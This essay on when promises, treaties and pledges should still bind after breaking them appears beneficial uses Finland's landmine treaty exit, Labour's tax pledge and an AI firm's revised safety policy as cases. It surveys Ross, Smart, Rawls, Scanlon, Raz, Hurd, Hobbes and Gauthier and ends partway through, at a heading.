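# Whether agreed obligations should bind once breaking them appears beneficial

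## When keeping a commitment comes to cost more than breaking it

People, states, political parties and companies often commit themselves to a course of action, and some later find that breaking the commitment looks better than keeping it. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have long disagreed about when the commitment should still bind them. Three recent cases illustrate the range of these situations.

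In July 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, Finland gave notice that it would leave the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, attributed the decision to the country's defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment".

The British Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising in its manifesto not to raise National Insurance, VAT or the rates of income tax, the government's three biggest sources of revenue. Two years later the government was short of money, and LBC's *Burnham urged to 'ditch manifesto tax promises' by top economist* reported that Charles Bean, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, wanted the party's likely next leader to break the promise.

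Anthropic, an American AI company, had promised to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Finland, Labour and Anthropic each weighed the costs and benefits again when it came time to keep their commitment. Defection means departing from an agreement because doing otherwise now looks better, whether by quiet evasion or open breach. None of the three cases is a clear example of this. Finland left through an exit that the treaty provides. Labour kept the headline rates on earnings unchanged and collected more income tax by freezing the thresholds at which each rate starts. Anthropic rewrote a policy that it had written itself.

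### What counts as a commitment

A commitment is a statement that gives others grounds to hold whoever makes it to a future course of action. Promises are the everyday form, and treaties, contracts, vows and pledges are similar.

Suppose four households share a well, and in June they discuss the dry August ahead. Marta might say of her lawn, "I doubt it will need watering." That is a prediction, and if it turns out wrong, she has made a mistake. "I'm not planning to water it" reports an intention. "I'd love to get through August without watering" expresses an aspiration, which her neighbours can't hold her to. Only "you can count on me not to water it" is a promise.

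The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius distinguished intentions from promises in *On Promises*, a chapter of his 1625 treatise on war and peace. He held that someone who sincerely states an intention and later drops it incurs no blame for the change itself, because the human mind has "a right to change its purpose". He also described an intermediate case, in which a person gives outward signs of a resolve to keep to the plan, and called the result an imperfect obligation. Many modern public statements fall somewhere between an intention and a promise. For instance, Anthropic (2026) now publishes safety targets that it calls "public goals" rather than "hard commitments", and says it will grade its own progress publicly.

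Speakers and listeners sometimes disagree afterwards about which of these things the speaker did. One contributor to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew tie him before they passed the Sirens. This is one person's recollection, but such statements could matter a good deal on some accounts of promising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's view that the obligation comes from deliberately leading someone to expect something when they want to be assured of it. On that view, a dozen conversations might create an obligation that the document did not, if employees can speak for the company.

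The person who makes a promise is the promisor, and the person who receives it is the promisee. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the promisee as having temporary authority over the promisor's choice in one specific matter. That authority includes the power to release the promisor from the obligation. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted that the promisee may annul a promise, but noted the awkward case where the promisee is dead or out of reach.

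The awkward case arises all the time with public pledges. Marta can knock on three doors in August and ask, but a governing party can't ask its voters without holding another election, and they may not even agree about what it owes them. Full Fact's *Has the government kept its pledge not to increase income tax rates?* (2026) cites a YouGov poll from before the November 2025 Budget in which 30% of respondents thought that freezing the higher-rate threshold would break Labour's promise, 26% thought it would not, and 44% did not know.

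Reliance is what others did, or gave up, because they expected the promisor to keep the promise. If one of Marta's neighbours planted tomatoes in June because of what she said, he may lose them when she runs her sprinkler. Lon Fuller and William Perdue argued in the 1930s that courts award damages for broken contracts according to this kind of loss. Philosophers dispute whether a breach also wrongs a promisee who lost nothing by it, and the answer depends on why promises bind.

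Promisors can limit a commitment when they make it by including an escape clause, a term that states when they may stop complying. Under the Ottawa Convention's escape clause, a state may withdraw on six months' notice with a full explanation of its reasons, but if it is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, the withdrawal has no effect until the conflict ends. Five states, including Finland, deposited their notices in the summer of 2025. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, counts this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. By the definition above, a state that leaves this way has not defected, though other parties expressed regret at their meeting that December.

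A unilateral commitment holds whatever other people do, but a conditional commitment holds only if named others do the same, or only as long as a stated condition lasts. "I won't water" and "I won't water as long as none of you do" require the same thing when nobody is watering, but only the first still binds once someone else starts.

### Beneficial for whom

People who say that breaking a commitment would be "beneficial" may mean that it would be better for the promisor, or better overall for everyone affected, including the promisee. Or they may be reporting that the promisor, who has a stake in the answer, judges it to be better. People easily slip from one meaning to another when they argue about broken promises.

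Labour's tax pledge shows that keeping the letter of a commitment can leave most of the people it was meant to protect worse off than openly breaking it would. In November 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, raised revenue by extending the freeze on income tax thresholds by three years, to April 2031, which let the government say it had kept its word on rates. Resolution Foundation's *Chancellor races ahead with cost of living support but huge tax rises* (2025) compared the freeze with an option she had hinted at and dropped, adding a penny to every rate of income tax, which would have raised a similar sum. Anyone with an income below £35,000 would have lost less from the extra penny, and all but the top tenth of the income distribution were worse off under the freeze.

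That comparison counts only pounds of tax. It leaves out any damage that openly breaking the pledge would have done to the next manifesto's credibility, which is much harder to measure, so it does not establish that breaking the pledge would have been better for everyone affected. It does show that a promisor can benefit from keeping the letter of a promise while the promisees lose by it.

At the moment of decision, though, the promisor has to rely on its own judgement, and this is where the third meaning causes trouble. In her 2024 Budget speech, Reeves said that extending the freeze "would hurt working people", and that she was keeping every tax promise in the manifesto and so would not extend it. A year later she extended it. Full Fact's *Has the chancellor kept Labour's manifesto commitments on tax?* (2025) quotes her telling Sky News that the manifesto had been "very clear it was the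 rates". She has a point about the wording, since the sentence in the manifesto mentions rates but not thresholds. But Reeves needed the money when she read the pledge that narrowly. Full Fact rated the income tax pledge "Unclear or disputed" and the wider pledge not to raise taxes on working people "Not kept".

Outsiders' judgement is less open to this suspicion. Bean called the tax promises "unwise constraints" from an economic point of view. MyJoyOnline's *Burnham has no scope to increase borrowing, think tank warns* quotes Stephen Millard of the National Institute of Economic and Social Research, who would look first at welfare spending, council tax and VAT exemptions, and break the manifesto promise only after that. Neither man had made the promise, so their view that breaking it would be better policy deserves more weight than the same view from a chancellor. But that is a view about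 policy, and it does not settle whether the party is free to act on it. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, evidently thought it was not, since he ruled out the increases, according to LBC's *Burnham pledges to 'honour his manifesto' and not raise taxes*. London Business News' *Badenoch targets Healey over billions in unfunded commitments* reports that his chancellor's first Budget kept the headline rates and left the thresholds frozen.

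### Why the calculation turns

A fresh calculation can favour breaking for at least three reasons:

(a) The temptation that the commitment was there to resist has arrived.

(b) Facts that nobody foresaw have come to light.

(c) Others are not keeping comparable commitments.

Marta promised not to water her lawn, but in mid-August she turns on the sprinkler. Her neighbours see the same act and the same loss of water whatever her reason was, but they will not all judge it the same way.

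If the reason is (a), the lawn has gone brown, as lawns do in August. Everyone at the June meeting knew this, which is why they wanted a promise from her, so the brown lawn hardly excuses her. Economists study many such situations under the name of time inconsistency, where the plan that is best to announce today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

If the reason is (b), a surveyor has found that the well draws on far more water than anyone believed, so her restraint saves nothing. Most people would expect her to tell the neighbours and ask for release, and would think a neighbour who refused was unreasonable. If she waters without asking, they have only a small complaint. If the reason is (c), two of the other households have been watering at night since July and the well is dropping anyway. Whether she is still bound then depends largely on what she said in June. If she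 made her promise conditional on the others keeping theirs, she is no longer bound. If it was unilateral, she still is, and the neighbour with the tomatoes, who has kept his side, can hold her to it.

People in Sidgwick's day also disagreed about reason (b), the unforeseen fact. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick thought that probably everyone would want the promisee to release the promisor once circumstances had changed the effects of keeping the promise. If the promisee refuses, some would say the promisor is still bound, while others would say that a considerable change ends the obligation, perhaps because every promise is tacitly understood to end in that case.

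Thomas Hobbes had a test for reason (c), the conduct of others, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. When each side of a covenant trusts the other to perform later, fear that the other side will not perform can void the covenant, but only if the fear comes from something "arising after the Covenant made", such as a new fact or a fresh sign of bad faith. Anything that did not stop a person from making a promise should not stop them from keeping it. So if Marta knew in June that two of her neighbours cheat every summer, and promised anyway, their cheating gives her no new excuse. Hobbes did not think the test would do much good where no common power rules both parties, because there all are "judges of the justnesse of their own fears". This is the interested judgement described in the previous section, applied to other people's behaviour.

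Real cases rarely fit only one of these categories. Finland's stated reason is (b), that Russia's war has profoundly changed the security environment. A critic could answer that the case is really (a), because a state loses little by giving up landmines until an invasion looks possible, so the ban was supposed to hold under exactly that threat. Abramson reports that when the treaty's members met in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the security concerns, while others denied that any military use of the weapons could outweigh the harm they do to people. Anthropic's executive gave reason (c), but the same critic could point out that the company already had rivals when it first published its policy in 2023. Promisors have a motive to describe their situation as (b) or (c), since (a) rarely excuses breaking a commitment.

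### The puzzle

If a promisor recalculates every time performance falls due, and performs only when that seems better than not performing, the promise adds nothing, because the promisor would have done the same without it. D. H. Hodgson made this argument in 1967 against act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. He imagined a society in which everyone holds that view and everyone knows it. Nobody there would rely on a promise. A defender might reply that breaking a promise disappoints expectations, and that the calculation includes this harm. But the promisee knows how the promisor decides, so she never had a reason to form those expectations. At most, the promise told her what the promisor intended at the time, and Grotius said that people may change their intentions without blame.

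Someone who never reconsiders a promise has the opposite problem. If the hedge catches fire, Marta should turn on the hose. Ukraine faces a real and harder case under the landmine treaty. It is a party to the treaty and is at war, so it cannot withdraw until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty, and the other parties answered that the treaty does not allow suspension. Mines may not be worth the harm they do to people, even for a country under invasion, but the rule binds a state most firmly when compliance is likely to hurt it most. There is a good argument for this rule, since a ban on a weapon of war would have little effect if it lapsed whenever a war began.

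Most disputed commitments lie between these extremes, where ordinary moral opinion is not much help because agreement ends at about the point where people start to question whether a promise binds. *Methods of Ethics* lists the conditions under which thoughtful people agree that it does. The promisor must know how the promisee understood the promise, and the promisee must be able to grant release but unwilling to. The promise must not have been obtained by force or fraud, or conflict with a definite earlier obligation. Keeping it must not harm the promisee or demand a disproportionate sacrifice of the promisor, and circumstances must not have materially changed. If any of these conditions fails, Sidgwick wrote, "the consensus seems to become evanescent". Finland would say that the last condition fails in its case, and Labour and its voters never settled the first.

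Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the question. Moral argument can establish what a promisor owes and to whom, but not whether anyone will keep a promise. Rational choice theory takes an agent's aims as given and can show whether an agent who cares only about outcomes could have reason to keep a costly promise. Economic models work out what follows from assumed payoffs, so their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Experiments show what people do and how they judge those who break their word, mostly for small stakes. The records of treaties and party pledges show how often states and parties comply, but promisors can choose to promise what they already meant to do, so a high rate of compliance may owe little to the promise. The record of AI developers is short and covers a handful of firms that mostly wrote their own rules. None of these records can show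 by itself that a promisor who broke its word ought to have kept it.

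## Moral arguments on whether a promise outweighs better consequences

In a well-known example from "What Makes Right Acts Right?", a chapter of *The Right and the Good*, W. D. Ross (1930) supposed that keeping a promise would bring 1,000 units of good to the promisee, while another act would bring 1,001 units to someone who had been promised nothing. The acts' results are otherwise equally good. If the right act is always the one that produces the most good, the promiser must break the promise for one extra unit. Ross doubted that people really think this, and he thought only a much larger gap could justify breaking the promise.

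Ross then considered a case with only one beneficiary. Suppose he has promised someone a particular benefit worth 1,000 units of good, but a different act would do that same person 1,001 units. Ross still thought he should keep the promise, so his objection to breaking it isn't only about taking from one person to give to another.

Ross held that a promise creates a "prima facie duty", which a person should fulfil unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Relieving distress is another duty of this kind, so he would miss a trivial appointment with a friend to help the victims of an accident. He had no formula for telling which duty is weightier. People study the situation and form an opinion, and they can't be certain that it is right.

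Utilitarians answered that the other effects of the two acts are never equal. Keeping a promise strengthens people's general confidence in promises, by an amount worth *x*, and breaking it weakens that confidence by *y*. They therefore compared 1,000 + *x* with 1,001 − *y* and concluded that keeping the promise produces more good. Ross replied by raising the benefit of breaking the promise to 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. After subtracting the damage *y*, breaking the promise produces 1,000 + *x* + *z*, which is *z* more than keeping it. The utilitarian must then break the promise, however small *z* is.

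The algebra is right, but it is hard to have a clear intuition about the small remainder left after subtracting damage that nobody can measure. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, quotes the philosopher Thomas Carson, who could not think of a single real case with values so precise. She offers her own case, in which a passenger on a delayed plane promises the stranger beside her to write a one-star review of the airline. He will never find out whether she did, the review will change nothing, and writing it will mildly annoy her. Liberman thinks the passenger has at least a weak obligation to write it anyway, but admits that people's reactions to such small stakes may be unclear.

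### Pickard-Cambridge's objections

W. A. Pickard-Cambridge attacked Ross's view in the journal *Mind* in 1932, and Ross answered him in *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, one of his Gifford lectures. Pickard-Cambridge thought Ross had underrated the damage that a broken promise does to general confidence. If people began to admire promise-breaking as shrewd, he wrote, many would imitate it and credit would collapse within six months. Ross agreed that this would be terrible, but replied that a utilitarian has to ask what *this* breach will cause, and one breach rarely makes people approve of breaches in general. Sometimes it has the opposite effect. Ross thought that Germany's violation of Belgian neutrality in 1914 had left impartial observers more convinced that states should observe treaties.

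Pickard-Cambridge also raised several cases that are awkward for Ross. In one, two musicians are ill, and one has promised to put a new E-string on the other's violin by five o'clock. At a quarter to five, the violin's owner is plainly dying. Nobody thinks the string still has to be fitted, which seems to show that the promise was binding only because of the good it would do. Ross answered that the promise had always depended on the owner being well enough to play, and that people leave such conditions unspoken because stating them would make conversation very tedious.

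This reply could excuse almost anything, so Ross limited it. An unspoken condition counts if the promisee would have accepted it had the promisor stated it at the time, but not if the promisor kept it secret or invented it later in his own interest. The limit works quite well on Marta's promise not to water her lawn. Her neighbours would never have accepted "unless the grass goes brown", but they might well have accepted "unless it turns out that my watering makes no difference", and perhaps "unless some of you are watering too". Ross knew that the vaguest condition, that circumstances have not greatly changed, is also the most dangerous, because states that want to break a treaty can usually say truthfully that circumstances have greatly changed.

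In another version of the case, the musician who made the promise gets worse, and fitting the string would now hurt him more than going without it would hurt his friend. Pickard-Cambridge thought the musician was no longer obliged to do it. Ross pointed out that anyone who promises on those terms is saying "I'll do it only if doing it costs me less than my not doing it costs you". He said people would want to know whether they were getting an ordinary promise or "a Pickard-Cambridge promise".

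Ross's best case removes nearly all the usual consequences of breaking a promise. A dying man hands over his property to someone who promises to pass it on to a third person, who knows nothing about it. Nobody else heard the promise. If the trustee can find a better use for the property, or judges that he would use it best himself, utilitarianism favours breaking the promise. Ross called doing so "an outrageous breach of trust".

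### Smart's desert island and Rawls's practice

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart considered a very similar case in "Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism" (1956) and drew the opposite conclusion. A man dying on a desert island makes his friend, the only other person there, promise to give his fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, the friend sees that a hospital could do far more good with the money. Smart thought he should give it to the hospital. He conceded that he would probably keep the promise himself, out of habit, and that other people might be right to condemn the friend if they found out, but neither point shows that the hospital was the wrong choice.

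Smart criticized utilitarians who follow a rule because it does good in general, but keep following it when they know that breaking it this time would do more good. He called this "rule worship". He saw no reason to obey a rule in a case where it does harm if the only reason for the rule is the good it does.

He assumed a promisor who has worked out the consequences and has complete faith in his own impartiality. Real promisors have a stake in the result, and Liberman notes that they are generally poor judges of it. An act utilitarian can therefore recommend a firm habit of keeping promises. Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian she discusses, imagines a man who promised his dying grandfather to return a nearly worthless statue to an abandoned temple. Selling it on the way would do slightly more good. Norcross thinks selling it would be right, but that a man with a healthy commitment to promises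 might be unable to do it, and might do more good over his life as a result. This argument gives fallible people a good reason to distrust a fresh calculation, but it gives the promise itself no weight once the calculation is known to be sound, which is where Ross and Smart disagree.

Further cases probably can't settle whether a promise outweighs better consequences, because, as the utilitarian Peter Singer observed, unusual cases can't move anyone who has more confidence in the utilitarian principle than in ordinary moral convictions. It may be more useful to ask what else the principle commits its defenders to. Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises — or none at all*, argues that if promises matter because assurance makes people better off, utilitarians must accept a wide duty to *make* promises. Two people who would be happier married, for example, would each have an obligation to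 propose. But most people think that promising is almost always optional.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, had offered utilitarians a way to account for the duty to keep promises in "Two Concepts of Rules", a year before Smart's article. He distinguished between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. The rules of baseball may have excellent utilitarian justifications, but a player can't cite them to justify making one move instead of another. Rawls argued that promising is a similar practice. Its purpose is to have people give up their freedom to act on whatever seems best later, so that others can plan. Someone who defends breaking a promise only by saying that it was best on the whole has misunderstood what he said when he promised. The practice allows some excuses, including that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences, but not a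 general appeal to utility.

Rawls's distinction explains well why people would want a practice of promising that doesn't allow such an appeal. It justifies having the practice, but it needs another premise to justify keeping a particular promise. The man from the desert island can admit that he breaks the rules of promising if he doesn't pay the jockey club, and still ask why he should follow them today, when nobody will know and the practice won't be harmed. Similarly, the rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but not whether a player should finish the game.

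Rawls later proposed a principle of fairness (1971). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, the principle requires people to follow the rules of an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily taken its benefits. Someone who makes a promise, benefits from the trust it creates and then breaks it is free-riding on everyone who keeps their promises. The principle therefore applies to individual promises, including the one on the island, but it makes the victim hard to identify. *Promises Practices and Reciprocity* (2014) describes the complaint that practice-based views turn a personal wrong into an impersonal breach of the rules. If Marta breaks her promise by watering her lawn, the neighbour with the tomatoes has a grievance that other people who make and rely on promises do not share. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace proposed a mixed theory, in which the practice explains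 why Marta has an obligation and the neighbour's betrayed trust explains why she wrongs him in particular.

### What the promisor owes the promisee

Three groups of philosophers have tried to explain that personal claim directly. They agree about many ordinary promises but disagree about what happens when circumstances change.

**Assurance.** Thomas Scanlon's answer is a rule that he calls Principle F. Applied to Marta, it goes as follows:

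1. She intentionally leads her neighbours to expect that she won't water the lawn unless they agree to it.
2. She knows that they want to be assured of this.
3. She speaks in order to assure them, and has good reason to think she has succeeded.
4. The neighbours know that she has these beliefs and intentions.
5. She means them to know it, and knows that they do.
6. They know that she knows and intends this too.

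If all six conditions hold, then "in the absence of special justification" she must not water unless they consent. The requirements for mutual knowledge exclude expectations raised by accident. Ross described a foreigner who mishears an innocent remark as a promise. He will be as disappointed as a real promisee, but Principle F creates no obligation because nobody intentionally led him to expect anything.

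Marta has no special justification when the temptation she promised to resist arrives (reason (a) in the list of why calculations change), because August is exactly what her neighbours wanted assurance about. If a surveyor finds that her restraint saves nothing (reason (b)), she may have one, though under the principle she can simply ask her neighbours for their consent while they are next door. If other households are cheating (reason (c)), the answer depends on whether she attached conditions to her assurance.

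Scanlon's critics argue that this account is circular. The neighbour needs a reason to trust Marta, and the obvious one is that her promise obliges her. But on Scanlon's account, she is obliged only if he has already come to trust her. Another problem is that the account seems to exempt people who break their word so often that nobody expects them to keep it, since their promises give no assurance.

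The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a promise changes which considerations the promisor may act on. As Riedener and Schwind describe his view in *The Point of Promises*, an obligation combines an ordinary reason to do something with an "exclusionary" reason not to act on certain reasons against doing it.

Suppose that Marta's promise not to water the lawn simply added 10 to the case for leaving it dry. If a green lawn is worth 6 to her, she keeps the promise. If her sister then announces a garden party, which adds another 5, the case for watering reaches 11 and she breaks it. On Raz's view, the promise excludes both the green lawn and the party from the calculation, so no number of similar reasons could justify watering. A fire in the hedge would still count, since nobody would think her promise had excluded that.

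Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, imagines that he has promised to go on holiday with a friend, and then gets a better invitation and a moderate injury. The promise rules out the invitation as a reason to cancel, but not the injury. If the injury alone justifies cancelling, the promise no longer binds him and he wrongs nobody. If only the injury and the invitation together outweigh the reasons to go, Owens thinks that he would be justified in cancelling but would still wrong his friend, because he would be acting partly on a reason his promise had ruled out.

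The exclusion account handles temptation better than the others because it explains why Marta shouldn't even weigh the consequences again when the grass turns brown. (David Gauthier's work and the literature on the "toxin puzzle", both in the theory of rational choice, address whether it can be rational to ignore reasons one can plainly see.) How the account handles unforeseen facts and other people's cheating depends on which reasons a promise excludes, and the theory doesn't specify them. Ross's limit on unspoken conditions would be a reasonable way to do so. The surveyor's report would then count, because the neighbours would have agreed in June that it should. The discovery that two of them are watering at night might also count, but probably not if everyone had known in June that they would.

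Owens thinks promises exist because people often want the right to decide what someone else will do, and want it for its own sake, not just to know what will happen. If you promise me a lift home, I get to decide whether you drive me. Seana Shiffrin instead grounds the power to promise in relationships, because she thinks people must be able to bind themselves to each other to have close relationships on terms of equal respect.

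On both accounts, Marta has handed a decision over, so her own view that watering would now be better doesn't settle the matter, and a brown lawn doesn't justify watering. The surveyor's report gives her neighbours a strong reason to release her, but the decision is theirs. On Owens's view, if one of them refused out of spite, she would wrong him by watering even if she were justified. Shiffrin's emphasis on equal respect suggests a less generous view of the spiteful neighbour, since he is using the promise to dominate her. Neighbours who cheat are in a poor position to complain if Marta waters too, but each neighbour holds a separate claim, so the cheats can't release her from what she owes the tomato grower.

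The promisee's authority to release the promisor explains why it matters to ask, even when the answer seems obvious. This explanation works less well when nobody can answer, as with promises to the dead or to an electorate, though the ethics of campaign promises is a separate subject.

### Losses, and promises that have lost their point

Some philosophers think all three accounts give the promisee too much. Judith Jarvis Thomson treated a promise as an invitation to rely on the promisor, and held that breaking it wrongs the promisee only if he suffers some loss or harm. Heidi Hurd goes further, denying that people must keep promises just because they made them. She recognises two duties that everyone has whether or not they promise: not to enrich oneself at another's expense, and to make good the losses one culpably causes. If the tomato grower planted because of what Marta said, she must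 either keep her word or leave him no worse off than if she had never given it. If nobody changed plans and she gains nothing at anyone's expense, she owes nothing, although Hurd adds that a virtuous person often does more than duty requires.

Hurd cares less about whether Marta turned on the sprinkler out of temptation or because of new facts than about who lost by it and whether Marta can repair the loss. Economists have a related doctrine of "efficient breach" for contracts. Hurd's view and the economists' doctrine are both attractive for promises about money. They are less attractive where the loss is hard to price, since a promisor who wants to break her word will tend to underestimate the damage. But Hurd's requirement that the repair be complete is demanding, and where full repair is impossible, she would have Marta keep the promise.

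Riedener and Schwind argue that a promissory obligation depends on the reason for the promise. In their example, a violinist promises her neighbour not to play on Sundays, and her obligation fades as he goes deaf over the years. They explain this by saying that every valid promise has a "point", a reason to do the thing for the promisee's sake that existed before the promise and that the promisor communicated in making it. Promising strengthens that reason and protects it against some competing ones. If the reason disappears, there is nothing left to strengthen, so the obligation disappears too, even if the promisee insists on it.

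A promisor could easily abuse this rule by deciding that her promise no longer has a point. Riedener and Schwind therefore rely on what the promisee would reasonably believe about the point, given the promisor's evidence, and not on the promisor's own opinion. In their example, a Christian promises to help baptise a friend's daughter for the good of the girl's soul, then becomes an atheist and decides that baptism is pointless. She still owes her friend her help, because he could reasonably believe in baptism even if he knew the arguments that changed her mind.

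The purpose of Marta's promise was to save water, and her brown lawn does not change that. A surveyor's report that no reasonable neighbour could dispute would remove that purpose. If the report is one expert's guess and the other neighbours have grounds to doubt it, she is still bound. The cheating case is harder, because her promise may have had more than one purpose. If the only purpose was to keep water in the well, and the well will run dry whatever she does, that purpose is gone. If the promise was also meant to make the households share a bad summer fairly, her restraint still serves that purpose, at least towards the neighbour who has kept his promise.

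Owens disagrees with this approach. He thinks that a person can wrong someone by breaking a promise that served no purpose, a "bare wronging". The test case in this debate is a promise to count the blades of grass in one's own garden, when both parties know there is no reason to. Riedener and Schwind reply that anyone who openly admits that the act is futile hasn't made a real promise. Their view fits most everyday cases better. Few people would think the violinist must keep her promise not to play on Sundays if the man she promised is deaf and holds her to it on a whim.

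### Where the threshold lies, and what remains after a breach

Immanuel Kant, as Ross reads him, thought that duties such as keeping promises allow no exception for the sake of duties such as relieving distress. Almost every later philosopher mentioned here rejects that, so they need to explain when consequences justify breaking a promise. Rawls accepted extremely severe consequences as an excuse, and Scanlon allowed exceptions with special justification, but neither phrase gives a numerical threshold.

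In his Gifford lecture, Ross suggested that a promised benefit is *n* times as binding as the same benefit unpromised, where *n* is always greater than 1. If *n* were 2, someone who had promised a benefit of 1,000 units should break the promise only for a benefit above 2,000 units. Ross declined to give *n* a definite value, but he said it is higher for an explicit, repeated promise than for a casual one, and higher for a recent promise than for an old one. The strength of the obligation also depends on how much the promisee values the promised service. A promise to visit a sick friend who longs for company is therefore harder to override than a promise to join a theatre party that won't miss you.

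Riedener and Schwind also argue that a promise multiplies the moral weight of doing what was promised, rather than adding a fixed amount. The weakest promises, such as one to pass on somebody's regards, hardly bind at all. If every promise added only that much, promising to look after an imprisoned friend's daughter would make very little difference, but it plainly makes a great deal. Multiplication also means that the more a commitment protects, the more good a breach must do to be right, so the promisor can't justify a breach just by showing that the gain is large.

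Pickard-Cambridge thought that this kind of weighing followed no principle and was just guessing. Ross answered that a utilitarian also has to weigh different kinds of goods and harms. He conceded that his own view makes borderline cases even harder, but it makes ordinary ones easier. In perhaps nine cases out of ten, he wrote, he could see at once that he should keep his promise, while a strict utilitarian would have to check each time for some slight advantage in breaking it.

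When better consequences justify breaking a promise, the duty to keep it still exists, but a stronger duty overrides it. Ross distinguished overriding a duty from abolishing it. Release by the promisee abolishes the duty, as does clear evidence that the promisee no longer wants the thing done. Impossibility also abolishes it, but may create another duty, as when a borrowed book is destroyed before its return. The duty remains if keeping the promise becomes more difficult, or turns out to do less good than something else or even to harm the promisee.

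The promisee still has a complaint even against a promisor who was right to break the promise. Owens gives the example of a parent who has to miss a promised lunch because a child is waiting for a lift home from school. The parent may be fully justified but has still wronged the friend, who can forgive it. Riedener and Schwind add that the promisor may also have to do the next best thing. A father who promised his children that he would give up smoking for the sake of his health, and then has a few cigarettes at a party, owes them an apology. He also has to stop again, because the reason for the promise still holds. In the case of the hedge fire, Marta would have to turn the hose off once the fire is out, tell the others how much water she used and replace the tomatoes if they die.

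### "If I don't, someone worse will"

One argument for breaking a commitment can make even a very harmful act look like the lesser evil. It applies when someone has promised not to do something, but another person will do it more recklessly if she holds back. On this argument, she should do it herself because the result would be better.

Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of the argument in 1973, using a case that involves no promise. George, a chemist with a young family, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal. On a utilitarian view, George should obviously take the job. Williams thought this view overlooks each person's special responsibility for what he himself does.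 A theory that compares George's work with another man's only by its outcome gives George no reason to care about his deepest convictions except as one more set of preferences.

Jonathan Glover, who was sympathetic to judging acts by their effects, examined the argument that one person's act makes no difference in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He accepted that the argument sometimes has force, but thought people use it too easily because they overlook the side effects of joining in. He imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No single bean makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but together the thefts leave the villagers without lunch. Four households will empty a shared well in the same way if each runs a sprinkler because it reasons that one won't lower the water.

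The argument's prediction is also often weak. A replacement may take time to find, may be less capable, or may hesitate after seeing someone refuse. Two rivals can also use the argument against each other. If each sincerely believes that the other is the reckless one, both break their word, and each then cites the other's breach as proof of having been right.

A promisor faces a difficulty that George doesn't, because the promisee received an assurance, or an authority, about what she in particular would do. Her forecast about a third party doesn't change that. Under Hobbes's test, she can't use the forecast as an excuse if she already knew about the third party when she promised. Smart thinks none of this matters once the consequences have been calculated correctly, while Ross gives it great weight but accepts that a big enough difference between her conduct and the replacement's could still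 outweigh it.

The argument is strongest when the promise was about a result that a third party is about to destroy anyway. Suppose a newcomer who was never part of the agreement is about to pump out the well to fill a swimming pool. Marta could use the last of the water on her vegetables, and leaving it would save nothing. On the point theory, she may no longer be bound. But her neighbours might reasonably think there is still time to stop the newcomer, or that they should divide what is left, and they live close enough for her to ask them.

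## Whether keeping a commitment can be rational once breaking it pays

Someone who accepts none of the moral theories of promising can still ask whether it makes sense to keep her word. Rational choice theory takes her goals as given, whether selfish or generous, and is about how she can best achieve them. Suppose she already has what she wanted from an agreement and only has to do her own part, which will require some sacrifice. It is hard to see what reason she has to do it.

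### The Foole and the sensible knave

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651; online as Standard Ebooks' *Of Other Laws of Nature*), Thomas Hobbes responds to a character he calls the Foole. The Foole argues that everyone has to look after his own survival, so it is reasonable to keep covenants when that helps and to break them when it doesn't. Hobbes thought covenants became valid only once a civil power could compel people to keep them. He answered the Foole for cases where such a power exists or where the other side has already performed.

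Hobbes replies that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A man who breaks a covenant in effect declares that he thinks it reasonable to cheat the people who help him. Others will take him in, or keep him, only if they misjudge him, and he can't sensibly rely on that for his safety. If he gets away with it, he has been lucky, and Hobbes didn't think luck could make the decision reasonable.

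This assumes that other people will probably find out, or that discovery would be so disastrous that no sensible person would risk it. Others learn nothing about a man from a breach they never notice. If he would gain 10 from a breach and lose 1,000 if his allies discovered it and abandoned him, he should keep his word unless the chance of discovery is below 1%. A loss that large is plausible in a war, but in a settled society he might lose only 50, and then he does better to break his word unless the chance of discovery is above 20%.

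A century later, in the conclusion of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described a "sensible knave" who exploits this gap. The knave agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule, but he cheats when doing so would add a good deal to his fortune and do little damage to society. Hume pointed out that knaves who mean to cheat moderately and in secret often get greedy and give themselves away. But he admitted that he had no argument likely to satisfy a man who feels no reluctance to cheat.

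*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) tells a story, adapted from Hume, in which the risk of discovery plays no part. Two farmers would both do better harvesting together than alone, and one farmer's crops ripen first. Once his neighbour has helped him, helping her in return would only burden him. He has sold his farm and is retiring to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect (economic models of repeated dealing cover the cases where he does), and he doesn't care about his neighbour. He therefore has no reason to help. His neighbour can foresee this, so she doesn't help him, and both harvest alone.

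Gauthier supposes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer a poor deceiver, so the farmer can't solve his problem by lying. He has to promise sincerely, and he can't do that while knowing that he will have no reason to keep his promise.

### Constrained maximisation

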